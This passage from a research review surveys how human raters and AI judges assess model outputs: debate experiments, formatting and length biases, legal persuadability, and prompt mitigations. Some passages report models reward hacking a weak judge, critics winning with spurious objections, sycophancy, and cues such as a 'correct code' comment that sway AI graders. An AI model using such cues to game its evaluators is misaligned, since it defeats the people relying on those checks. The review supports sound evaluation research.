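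- Where it was wrong, the quotations did no harm (64%, against 61.5% without help). Adding the reasoning and verdict pushed raters significantly below their unassisted level.

So the quotations helped raters judge the sentence, while the verdict also encouraged them to copy the fact-checker. Of the aids Jain and colleagues tried, only the quotations helped raters when the fact-checker was right without hurting them when it was wrong.

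Practice may help too. In a later wave with the same pool of raters, those working without assistance were 82.7% accurate on the full set of 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. By then, the quotations no longer improved accuracy on the hard sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence reduced it. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, but they did not assign practice at random, and weaker raters may have left the pool.

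The evidence that expertise helps raters is indirect. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people with a chatbot's help outperformed both the chatbot and unassisted people. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one turn with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The reanalysis suggests that many participants did well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. This knowledge makes raters more accurate but no better at evaluating an argument, and it stops helping when the model's answers go beyond what the rater knows.

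Checklists are another common recommendation. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), lawyers scored AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks against expert-written checklists, and also chose between the same answers in pairs. The researchers had prompted a model to write the answers at three levels of quality. This design can show which method ranks the answers better, but not whether a checklist makes a lawyer less sensitive to style, because the researchers varied the intended quality and didn't vary style separately.

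Some developers already assume that tools help. The guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, let annotators consult search engines and leading chatbots under strict rules. Judging by the fact-checking results, search engines are probably safer, since a chatbot is likely to give a verdict along with its evidence.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Sometimes a rater can't check an answer at all. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) created this situation with science fiction stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a language model read a story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge sees the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story.

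The questions come from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Khan and colleagues used hard questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and paired the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. The debate has three rounds. In each round, both models write up to 150 words at the same time, and from the second round they can respond to each other. They may quote the story, and a program checks each quotation against the text and labels it verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations.

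In one baseline, judges guessed without help. In the other, called *consultancy*, a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and the judge or a stand-in model could question this consultant. The consultant could write 300 words per round, so that judges read about as much as they did in a debate.

| | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
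| GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Guessing at random would give 50%. The 88% and 78% come from the same 47 questions, while the 60% for unaided people comes from a separate batch of 24, so the first two are more directly comparable. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story itself, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap.

The human judges also had a good sense of when they were right. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, were better after debates than after hearing from a lone adviser. If anything, they were slightly underconfident. When the researchers discarded debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when it judged the same transcripts.

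Debate seems to help mainly by making judges better able to assess answers, because it shows them evidence. In a survey, 13 of 16 judges said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts. In two thirds of the wrong debate verdicts, the model defending the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly, while the judge's inattention played a part in only a quarter. When judges had only one adviser, they usually erred because they could not get a dishonest adviser to reveal the passage that would have settled the question.

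The experiment is much less informative about motivation. The researchers selected their 21 judges from 30 recruits partly for the quality of their written explanations. The judges were careful and knew that someone would read their reasons, and the experiment had no careless group to compare them with.

### Why more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts

Making both debaters more persuasive helped the judge. Khan and colleagues did this mostly by selecting arguments rather than by training the model. The model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model, which had not read the story, picked the one it found most convincing. The procedure never used the correct answer.

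What matters is which side gains more from the selection. The researchers rated each debater on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, once for arguing the correct answer (E_C) and once for arguing the incorrect one (E_I). When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge's expected accuracy is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_C − E_I)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, so only the gap between the two ratings matters. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a gap of about 200 points. In a tournament of 20 debaters, the more persuasive debaters had larger gaps, so persuasiveness favoured the correct side.

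The quotations probably explain much of this. A story usually contains more support for the correct answer than for the wrong one, so a model that writes many versions has a good chance of finding a decisive passage. A model defending the wrong answer has less to find, however hard it searches, and its opponent can point out what it left out. The AI judge's accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotations and rose when they removed the arguments instead, so the arguments evidently helped the wrong side more.

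With a lone adviser, the same kind of selection lowered accuracy. An adviser arguing for the wrong answer can quote selectively, and nobody supplies the missing passage. Khan and colleagues add that their models had already learned to argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, which left more room to improve the arguments for incorrect answers.

Most of this evidence comes from AI judges. People were also less accurate when two weaker models debated, which fits the pattern. But these were different models arguing about different questions, so persuasiveness was not the only difference.

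### Later debates, and cases where persuasion won

Outside a reading test, a single text rarely settles the question, and judges often already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Participants judged factual claims, for example about how well cloth masks work, before and after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven points. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges were also better calibrated with debate, but they were overconfident, unlike the judges of the science fiction debates.

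The sessions with a single adviser show most clearly that a judge can be persuaded to give up a correct answer. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and the judge switched in about half of them. Rahman and colleagues found that judges who accepted the consensus were easier to mislead, switching about 60% of the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3%, which is below chance, to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while a lone adviser again made no reliable difference. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would make the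 final figure compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 67%. Debate clearly made these judges more accurate, but it is less clear that they ended up better than chance.

Simpler versions of the idea have helped less. Recchia and colleagues showed half of their participants arguments for both answers before the chat. This did not reliably raise overall accuracy, but in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, accuracy did rise where the model's own answer was wrong. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two fact-checks with opposite verdicts, the raters were about as accurate as they were without help. The researchers suspect that raters may have ignored both fact-checks. Opposing arguments may help only when the two sides respond to each other, or when the judge has something to check them against, but these studies differ in too many ways to tell.

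Results with AI judges are even more mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. The researchers also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts, after instructing some members to hold true background beliefs and others false ones. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those in the minority with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where the rates were 11.1% and 27.8% respectively. The wrong side may have argued better in the single-model panels, or its members may have held more firmly to the beliefs in their instructions.

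Training debaters puts far more pressure on the judge than selecting their best arguments does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. The solver earned reward when the judge accepted its answer, and the critic earned reward when the judge rejected it. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then held up through much more training.

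This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end this way by default. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Khan and colleagues had also capped the length of arguments, because in their early tests GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, preferred longer arguments even when they were worse.

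## Same content, different presentation: what AI judges prefer

Researchers discovered GPT-4-Turbo's preference for long arguments by accident, in an experiment about debate, but others have looked for such preferences on purpose. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues made an early and strong claim in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024). They altered one chat model's answers in several ways and had an AI judge score each version on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone, without changing the facts, lowered it by 96%.

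The judge penalised sarcasm far more than error, but many human readers might do the same. Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to grade answers overall and on criteria including style and correctness. The overall grades correlated almost perfectly with the style grades (0.999), but also strongly with the correctness grades (0.88). Because the same judge gave all the grades, a good overall impression may have raised the style grade rather than the reverse.

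### Five judges on matched answers

Pairs like the egg answers separate style from content more cleanly. Soumik built them from fifty questions on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. Between April and June 2025, five judges compared them: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The result for each kind of pair is a signed score:

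bias = share of verdicts for the target − share of verdicts for the other answer

The target is the markdown version, the longer version or the answer shown first, depending on the test. Ties count for neither side. A score of zero means no overall preference, and +1 means the judge chose the target every time. A judge that chose markdown in 88% of pairs and never called a tie would score +0.76. Soumik showed each style pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a preference for whichever answer came first could not count as a preference for markdown.

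| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Chose complete answer over cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

The position of an answer had almost no effect. When the judges saw two copies of the same answer, none of their position-bias scores exceeded 0.04, although earlier studies had treated this bias as a major problem.

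Llama and both Gemini models tended to prefer the longer answer even when the extra words added no facts. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer. Claude's −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one in fifty verdicts, which may be chance.

These figures are based on each answer's actual length, which matters because 16 of the 50 "expanded" answers were shorter than the originals. Soumik had first scored the pairs by position. The corrected figures contradict a leftover claim from that analysis that all five judges preferred concise answers.

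The last column of the table covers 25 thorough answers and their shortened copies. The high rates for Claude and GPT-4o are good evidence that they respond to content, since neither favoured length for its own sake. The rates are weaker evidence for the other three judges, because a judge that only favoured long answers would do just as well. But Gemini 2.5 Pro must have been responding to more than length, because it chose the longer answer every time when it was more complete and much less consistently when it was only padded. The test is also fairly easy, because a text that stops early is easy to spot, even when it ends with a full sentence.

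### Judges compared with readers

A preference for markdown is a bias only if the layout doesn't help the reader. Two people compared thirty pairs and picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83% and Llama 73%. GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time, close to the human rate.

The readers called no ties, but Llama called a tie on about a quarter of the pairs and picked prose on only 3%. Llama chose markdown on 73% of all pairs, but excluding ties raises that to about 96%, so the 73% figure makes it look closer to the readers than it was. With ties excluded, GPT-4o chose markdown 57% of the time, which matches the readers' rate.

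Two annotators are too few to represent readers in general. The plausible range for their preference reaches only about 69%, below the rates of all four judges, but it accounts only for chance in these two people's choices, and other readers may like formatting more. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 human votes from the French chat comparison site Compar:IA and found that bold text had the strongest association with winning of the five formatting features studied. The votes came from ordinary conversations, so the answers with more bold text may also have been better in other ways.

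The judges' preference also depended on the topic. Claude chose markdown in every mathematics and factual pair but had no preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose, with a score of −0.45. Each of these scores rests on only 20 comparisons. Still, the pattern makes sense, because headings and lists should help more with a calculation than with a story. Soumik acknowledges that the judges may be responding to a real advantage of markdown in technical answers. Testing this would require human ratings for each topic, and thirty pairs are too few to split by topic.

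The size of the effect also depends on the test material. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measured style bias by putting a single bullet before an otherwise identical answer, and found that the score changed with the length of the text after the bullet. A figure such as +0.76 therefore describes a judge on one set of pairs, and could be quite different on another.

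*Auditing the Judge*, a study presented at a 2026 machine learning workshop, gives human verdicts a larger role. Its method, HUB-J, first searches cases where an AI judge disagreed with people for features that might explain the disagreement. It then takes cases where the judge and people agreed, adds one feature at a time to an answer, and counts how often the judge changes its verdict. HUB-J therefore measures each bias on different cases from the ones that suggested it.

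According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, a news report on the November 2026 preprint, the search used 1,830 cases in which a judge contradicted a unanimous human verdict. The average reversal rates were:

- 28.6% when the researchers recast an answer as a comprehensive list
- 19.6% when they made it focus on implementation
- 15.4% for a professional tone
- 8.3% for technical jargon
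- 7.9% for a narrative structure

GPT-4o reversed its verdict in 39.4% of the list rewrites, even though it was nearly neutral about markdown in the matched pairs. The reversal rate counts every changed verdict, while the signed score from the matched pairs lets preferences for markdown and prose cancel out. Some reversals could also be reasonable responses to content, because an answer rewritten as a "comprehensive" list may cover more ground, and one that focuses on implementation may be more useful.

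HUB-J's correction uses a regression to estimate how strongly each feature influences the judge's verdict, then removes that estimated influence without changing the judge itself. EconoTimes reports that this repaired about 31.8% of the shifts the biases had caused, so roughly two thirds remained.

### When the worse answer has the better presentation

Favoring the better formatted answer does little harm to a comparison between two answers with the same content, but it is more serious when formatting makes a judge choose a worse answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* with their JudgeBiasBench benchmark. They started with pairs in which people had preferred one answer, then had a language model add a cue to the worse answer and weaken the same cue in the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers dropped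 those where it no longer agreed with the human verdict.

The benchmark covers twelve biases, some of which it tests by changing the context or the order instead of the answers. It measures the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. Across all twelve biases, this share was 35.2% for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest of 18 judges. Among the cues, formatting overturned the most of Claude's correct verdicts (22.1%), compared with 11.2% for length, 5.9% for an assertive tone and 3.1% for citations. OpenAI's o4-mini did better with formatting (13.7%) and worse with length (30.5%).

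Seven of the 18 judges were reward models. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models lost 11.4% of their correct verdicts over the nine biases that apply to reward models, about half the rate of an older Skywork model. Zhou and colleagues credit larger and cleaner training data. Accuracy on the original pairs was a poor predictor of these losses. Another reward model of the same size was as accurate as Skywork-Reward-V2 (about 83%) but lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts. Prometheus, a small model fine-tuned for judging, had the worst overall rate, at 42.4%.

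These rates overstate the damage, especially for the better judges, because they ignore verdicts that change from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, and by these counts its accuracy fell from 83.9% to about 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,087 changes for the worse and only 118 for the better, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to about 47.6%. One of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models had 288 changes for the worse and 243 for the better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the strong judges' changed verdicts therefore seem to come from inconsistency on close pairs, with a smaller effect from the cue. Gemini 2.5 Pro's check may also have made the test easier for other strong models by removing pairs that would have fooled them too.

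*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how style and substance affect the evaluation of research ideas. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 15 versions each of 600 ideas from machine learning conference papers. Some versions change only the presentation, making the idea wordier, grander or more confident. Others remove supporting substance, introduce a logical flaw or add useful detail. The benchmark can therefore measure how much style changes a judge's scores and whether those scores reflect real differences in quality.

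Four general-purpose models scored a sound, plainly written idea above a weak idea presented persuasively in 55% of cases on average, but results varied widely between models. Without background literature, the small model Qwen3.5-4B got 94% of these comparisons right and Llama 3.1 8B got 1%. Equal scores count as failures, so Llama did not necessarily prefer the weak ideas.

Low sensitivity to style does not always mean that a judge responds to argument. Style hardly affected the scores of OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned to write scientific reviews, when it had literature from the field to consult. But this was mainly because it gave everything nearly the same score, and it never scored the stronger version of an idea above the weaker one.

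Style changed which ideas would have been selected. Rewriting changed 4.6% of the top five places and 15.9% of the top thirty, compared with the plain versions. Two annotators found that about 93% of a sample of rewrites kept the original substance, compared with 87.5% for the most heavily hyped versions. Style affected clarity the most of the five qualities the judges scored, which is partly appropriate because clarity depends on how an idea is written.

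This defence is weaker for program code, because a variable's name has no effect on whether a program works. In Moon, Hwang and colleagues' *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026), AI judges decided whether solutions to programming problems were correct. When the researchers replaced the variable names with strings of 24 random letters, the share of correct Python solutions that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted rose from 80% to 84%, but the share of faulty ones it rejected fell from 64% to 52%. Random names make a program harder for people to read, so the judge was not rewarding readability.

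Longer names increased the effect. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may take them as a sign of sophistication. The judge may instead have had more trouble tracing errors in obscure code and graded the program less strictly as a result. Either way, the judge became more lenient for a reason unrelated to correctness.

An even cruder cue, the comment "correct code" at the top of a program, raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of correct Python solutions from 49% to 83% and lowered its rejection of faulty ones from 84% to 58%. A comment attributing the code to an expert had much less effect. Comments that described the wrong task lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%.

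### Searching for biases nobody has listed

All these tests except HUB-J start from a list of suspected cues. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new ones. A large "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to include a known bias. When the judge gives a wrong verdict, it has to explain it and then elaborate on the explanation. The teacher uses these explanations to propose biases that might have led to the wrong verdicts, and merges duplicates. A proposed bias goes on the list if adding it to a separate set of answers raises the judge's error rate, and the search then repeats with the longer list.

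The search found 48 biases in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 27 in the 7-billion-parameter version and 19 in the 14-billion-parameter version. The new ones included preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text exactly. The totals are probably too high, because a bias counted even if it raised errors only slightly. But the decline with model size suggests that stronger judges have fewer such biases.

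Lai and colleagues tested whether the rewrites worked only by making the worse answers longer. In two models, rewriting had raised the error rate by about 20 percentage points. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to their original length, the increases fell to 3.0 and 1.4 points. They conclude that length is not the main cause. The remaining increases suggest some effect beyond length, but most of the original effect disappeared. Cutting an answer can also remove the added cue, so the test can't show how much of the effect was due to length.

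They also built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, on which GPT-4o made errors in 74.7% of cases and Doubao-Seed-1.6, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, in 20.4%. Guessing would give 50%. They kept only pairs of answers that another model, Qwen3-32B, had misjudged in both orders, so the pairs are much harder than those a judge would normally see. The rates show that judges share weaknesses, but that some are far less prone to them than others.

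### Changing the prompt

Developers can try to reduce these biases without retraining a judge. Soumik tested several ways to do this on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human verdicts. One prompt asked for scores on five criteria, and another asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A third method asked for the verdict twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The last column shows the results of combining all three. The figures are the percentage of verdicts that matched the human ones.

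| Judge | Simple prompt | Five criteria | Step by step | Swapped order | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.7 |

The combined method clearly helped Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and probably Llama. Nothing reliably helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, and the five criteria on their own made no significant difference to any judge.

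Some of the improvement may come from calling more ties. People called a tie on 24% of these pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called one on 4% with the simple prompt and 16% with the combined method. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other is only superficially appealing, a tie is always wrong. There, swapping the order of the answers lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct verdicts from 73% to 62%, while step-by-step analysis raised Claude's from 74% to 87%.

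Better agreement with people did not always mean less bias. Step-by-step analysis lowered Claude's markdown score from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. The combined method brought Claude's verdicts closest to people's on MT-Bench, but it raised Claude's markdown score slightly, from +0.68 to +0.73. Step-by-step analysis also gave GPT-4o a new preference for longer answers, moving its score from −0.04 to +0.26. A developer who checks only agreement with people could therefore miss a bias that a new prompt has left in place or created.

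Warning a judge about style can also make its judgments worse. Qwen3.5-4B preferred sound ideas to well-packaged weak ones 90% of the time, but only 77% of the time when Ji and colleagues told it to consider the influence of style before scoring. The rate rose to about 95% when a separate model, trained to identify the style of each text, passed that information to the judge.

Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before scoring code. This roughly halved the average effect of the cues on faulty programs, but it helped little with correct ones and lowered the judge's accuracy on the original code from 71.6% to 66.8%.

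### How current judges do

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested newer ones in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used tests from CALM, the catalogue of twelve biases in *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which found that even strong judges had several of them. Nine of the twelve suited the new study, including position, padding, fake citations, emotional tone and claims about what most people prefer.

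The study allows for the instability that complicates the JudgeBiasBench figures. Each judge saw every original prompt twice, and the researchers subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repeating the prompt

For example, if a fake citation changed 12% of verdicts and repetition changed 4%, the excess would be 8 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only when its confidence interval is entirely above 5 points.

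The 2026 language models hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. They were also less biased than typed decision models, a newer and cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight typed decision models were biased in at least three of twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical one's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the 2026 language models in the study, so a recent base model does not by itself make a judge robust. The same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge.

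The effects of presentation can be small, and they vary between judges. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports a November test of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in which changing the author's name on a text had only small effects, which differed between companies. The OpenAI model marked down work credited to rival models, while the Anthropic model marked it up. Hou and colleagues found length bias in three of their four AI judges but not in Skywork. When cues changed a typed decision model's verdict, it was usually one the model had given with low confidence.

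Correcting for formatting may also change a ranking less than the bias scores suggest. In the French votes, model ratings with and without the correction correlated at 0.985, though some models moved noticeably and several that used a lot of formatting fell. But those were human votes, and an AI judge that picks markdown 97% of the time could distort a ranking more than voters do.

The CALM tests don't include markdown, which had the largest effect of any cue in the matched pairs and was one of the most persistent in JudgeBiasBench. A November 2026 preprint reported GPT-4o's high reversal rate for lists, but the model dates from 2024. The newest judges are clearly less swayed by answer order, but their preference for formatting remains largely untested.

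## Courtroom and debate arguments: substance, rhetoric and the judge's own beliefs

Tests of formatting change how an answer looks but keep its argument fixed. To find out whether an AI judge responds to the argument, researchers have to vary that too. Court cases suit this purpose because each side gives reasons for the opposite verdict. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) uses fifteen appeals on which the real judges disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The experiment measures how far the verdict depends on who argued the case, rather than how often it is right, because no verdict in such a case is plainly correct.

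Four language models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote several arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, written by two different advocates, and named the winner. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judges, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning. For each pair of advocates, A and B, they calculated

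persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| / (2 × number of trials)

The score is 0 if the two advocates win equally often, 0.25 if one wins 75% of the trials, and 0.5 if one always wins. Advocates took sides at random, so the merits of the cases should cancel out. Averaged over all pairs, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. The formula ignores which advocate is ahead, so a judge that chose at random would still score about 0.04 in an experiment of this size.

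A low score may mean that the judge formed its own view of the case and kept to it, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to distinguish these explanations. In one, they repeated trials with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. In the other, the judge first decided a case without any arguments, then decided it afresh after reading an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had rejected.

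| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Verdict changed when order reversed | Verdict changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Gemini and GPT-5 nano are about equally hard to persuade by the measure in the first column. But changing only the order of the arguments changed GPT-5 nano's verdict in more than half of the trials, and it usually gave in to a single argument. Its low score reflects inconsistent judgments, while Gemini mostly kept to its own view. DeepSeek was good at picking the stronger advocate in either order, yet a one-sided argument changed its verdict three times out of four. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent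 LLM Debates* (2025) describes a similar weakness in open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Even small models arguing for false claims led the judge to make confident errors.

Some of the changes in the middle column may be ordinary inconsistency. Without any arguments, Gemini departed from its usual verdict 8% of the time. Two identical runs would therefore disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases, which could account for its 11%. Claude departed from its usual verdict only 3% of the time, so order probably did affect its verdicts.

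Claude also changed its verdict in 55% of trials when the conversation included its earlier verdict, compared with 11% when it did not. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. When two advocates disagree, there is no single user position to agree with.

### Legal content or rhetorical form

An advocate can win by raising a point that its opponent missed or by arguing the same points better. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis repeated the experiment, giving every advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the judges preferred GPT-5.1 because it found better legal points, giving those points to GPT-4o should have narrowed the gap. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

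A more direct test set an advocate with the summary against the same model without it, before four judges. GPT-4o with the summary won 61% of trials on average, and GPT-5.1 with the summary won 54%. With the same judges, the strongest advocate beat the weakest about 80% of the time, whether or not they both had the summary. The lawyers' points therefore helped, but they explain little of the gap between strong and weak advocates.

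The rest is not necessarily rhetoric. Suttle and Lillis include in it everything other than new points that makes an argument convincing, including its logical structure, which a judge should respond to. GPT-5.1 based its main argument on the wording of the law in 35% of its submissions, compared with 14% for GPT-4o, which usually appealed to the law's purpose. Submissions based on wording won more often. This looks like a difference in substance, although advocates may appeal to purpose mainly when the wording is against them. The labels for main arguments are also rough, because the AI model that assigned them matched the human reference labels only half the time.

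Length probably had little effect, since every advocate had the same limit. The number of separate arguments, which uninvolved people had used as a cue in the classic experiments, had no consistent effect. The side with more arguments won 59% of the time when Qwen3-8B judged and 43% when Gemini 3 Pro judged.

Suttle and Lillis also compared the three legal systems. They expected the models to know American law best and Irish law least, and persuadability tended to follow that order. Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuadability score was 0.20 on American cases and 0.07 on Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis take this as a sign that judges respond to legal content, since a judge that knows the law can better recognise a good legal argument. But the study had only five cases per country, so the American cases may have given advocates more material for their arguments.

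### How AI judges compare with human readers

Two law graduates compared the same arguments in 180 pairs, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. Both chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often (66% and 59% of the time), in agreement with the AI judges. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate did. One chose GPT-4o's arguments 49% of the time, about as often as Gemini's and more often than Claude's. The other chose them 44% of the time and chose Gemini's least often, at 33%.

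The AI judges may therefore be responding to something that the graduates didn't value. But the graduates are a weak standard, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also did a different task, since the AI judges chose between opposing sides.

An earlier paper, *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), used far more human ratings. Its data were 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each from a debating project at IBM, some by expert debaters and others by automatic systems of varying quality. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5, and 23 language models then rated the same speeches.

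The larger models ranked the speeches much as people did, and a few agreed with individual raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. But the models gave lower scores than people did, especially to weak speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave expert speeches about 4, as the human raters did, but gave speeches by the old model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Its scores therefore show a wider gap between good and bad speakers than the human ratings do.

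All five judges that Sternlicht and colleagues selected for a further test rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the expert debaters. No people rated the new speeches, so it isn't clear whether listeners would agree. GPT-4.1's speeches were neat paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the experts' were transcripts of people talking. The judges gave each speech a single overall score, so we can't tell whether they preferred GPT-4.1's arguments or its neater structure.

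### A precedent against a sympathetic defendant

Legal rules make it easier to say what a judge should ignore. In 2016 the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 American federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether a conviction required him to have directed his help specifically towards the crimes. Half of the judges received a precedent that imposed this requirement, which favoured overturning the conviction. The others received one that rejected it. Separately, the researchers described the defendant as either a remorseful man who worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. They later repeated the experiment with 91 students.

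In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the same case 100 times, 25 times in each of four combinations. The table shows how often GPT-4o upheld the conviction in each combination.

| Precedent | Defendant | Federal judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Against conviction | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
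| Against conviction | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when it did not. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The federal judges, by contrast, upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction much more often, and precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. Almost all of their sympathy effect comes from the first two rows of the table, and each of their percentages is based on about eight judges. They also upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent was against it, which is hard to explain except as chance.

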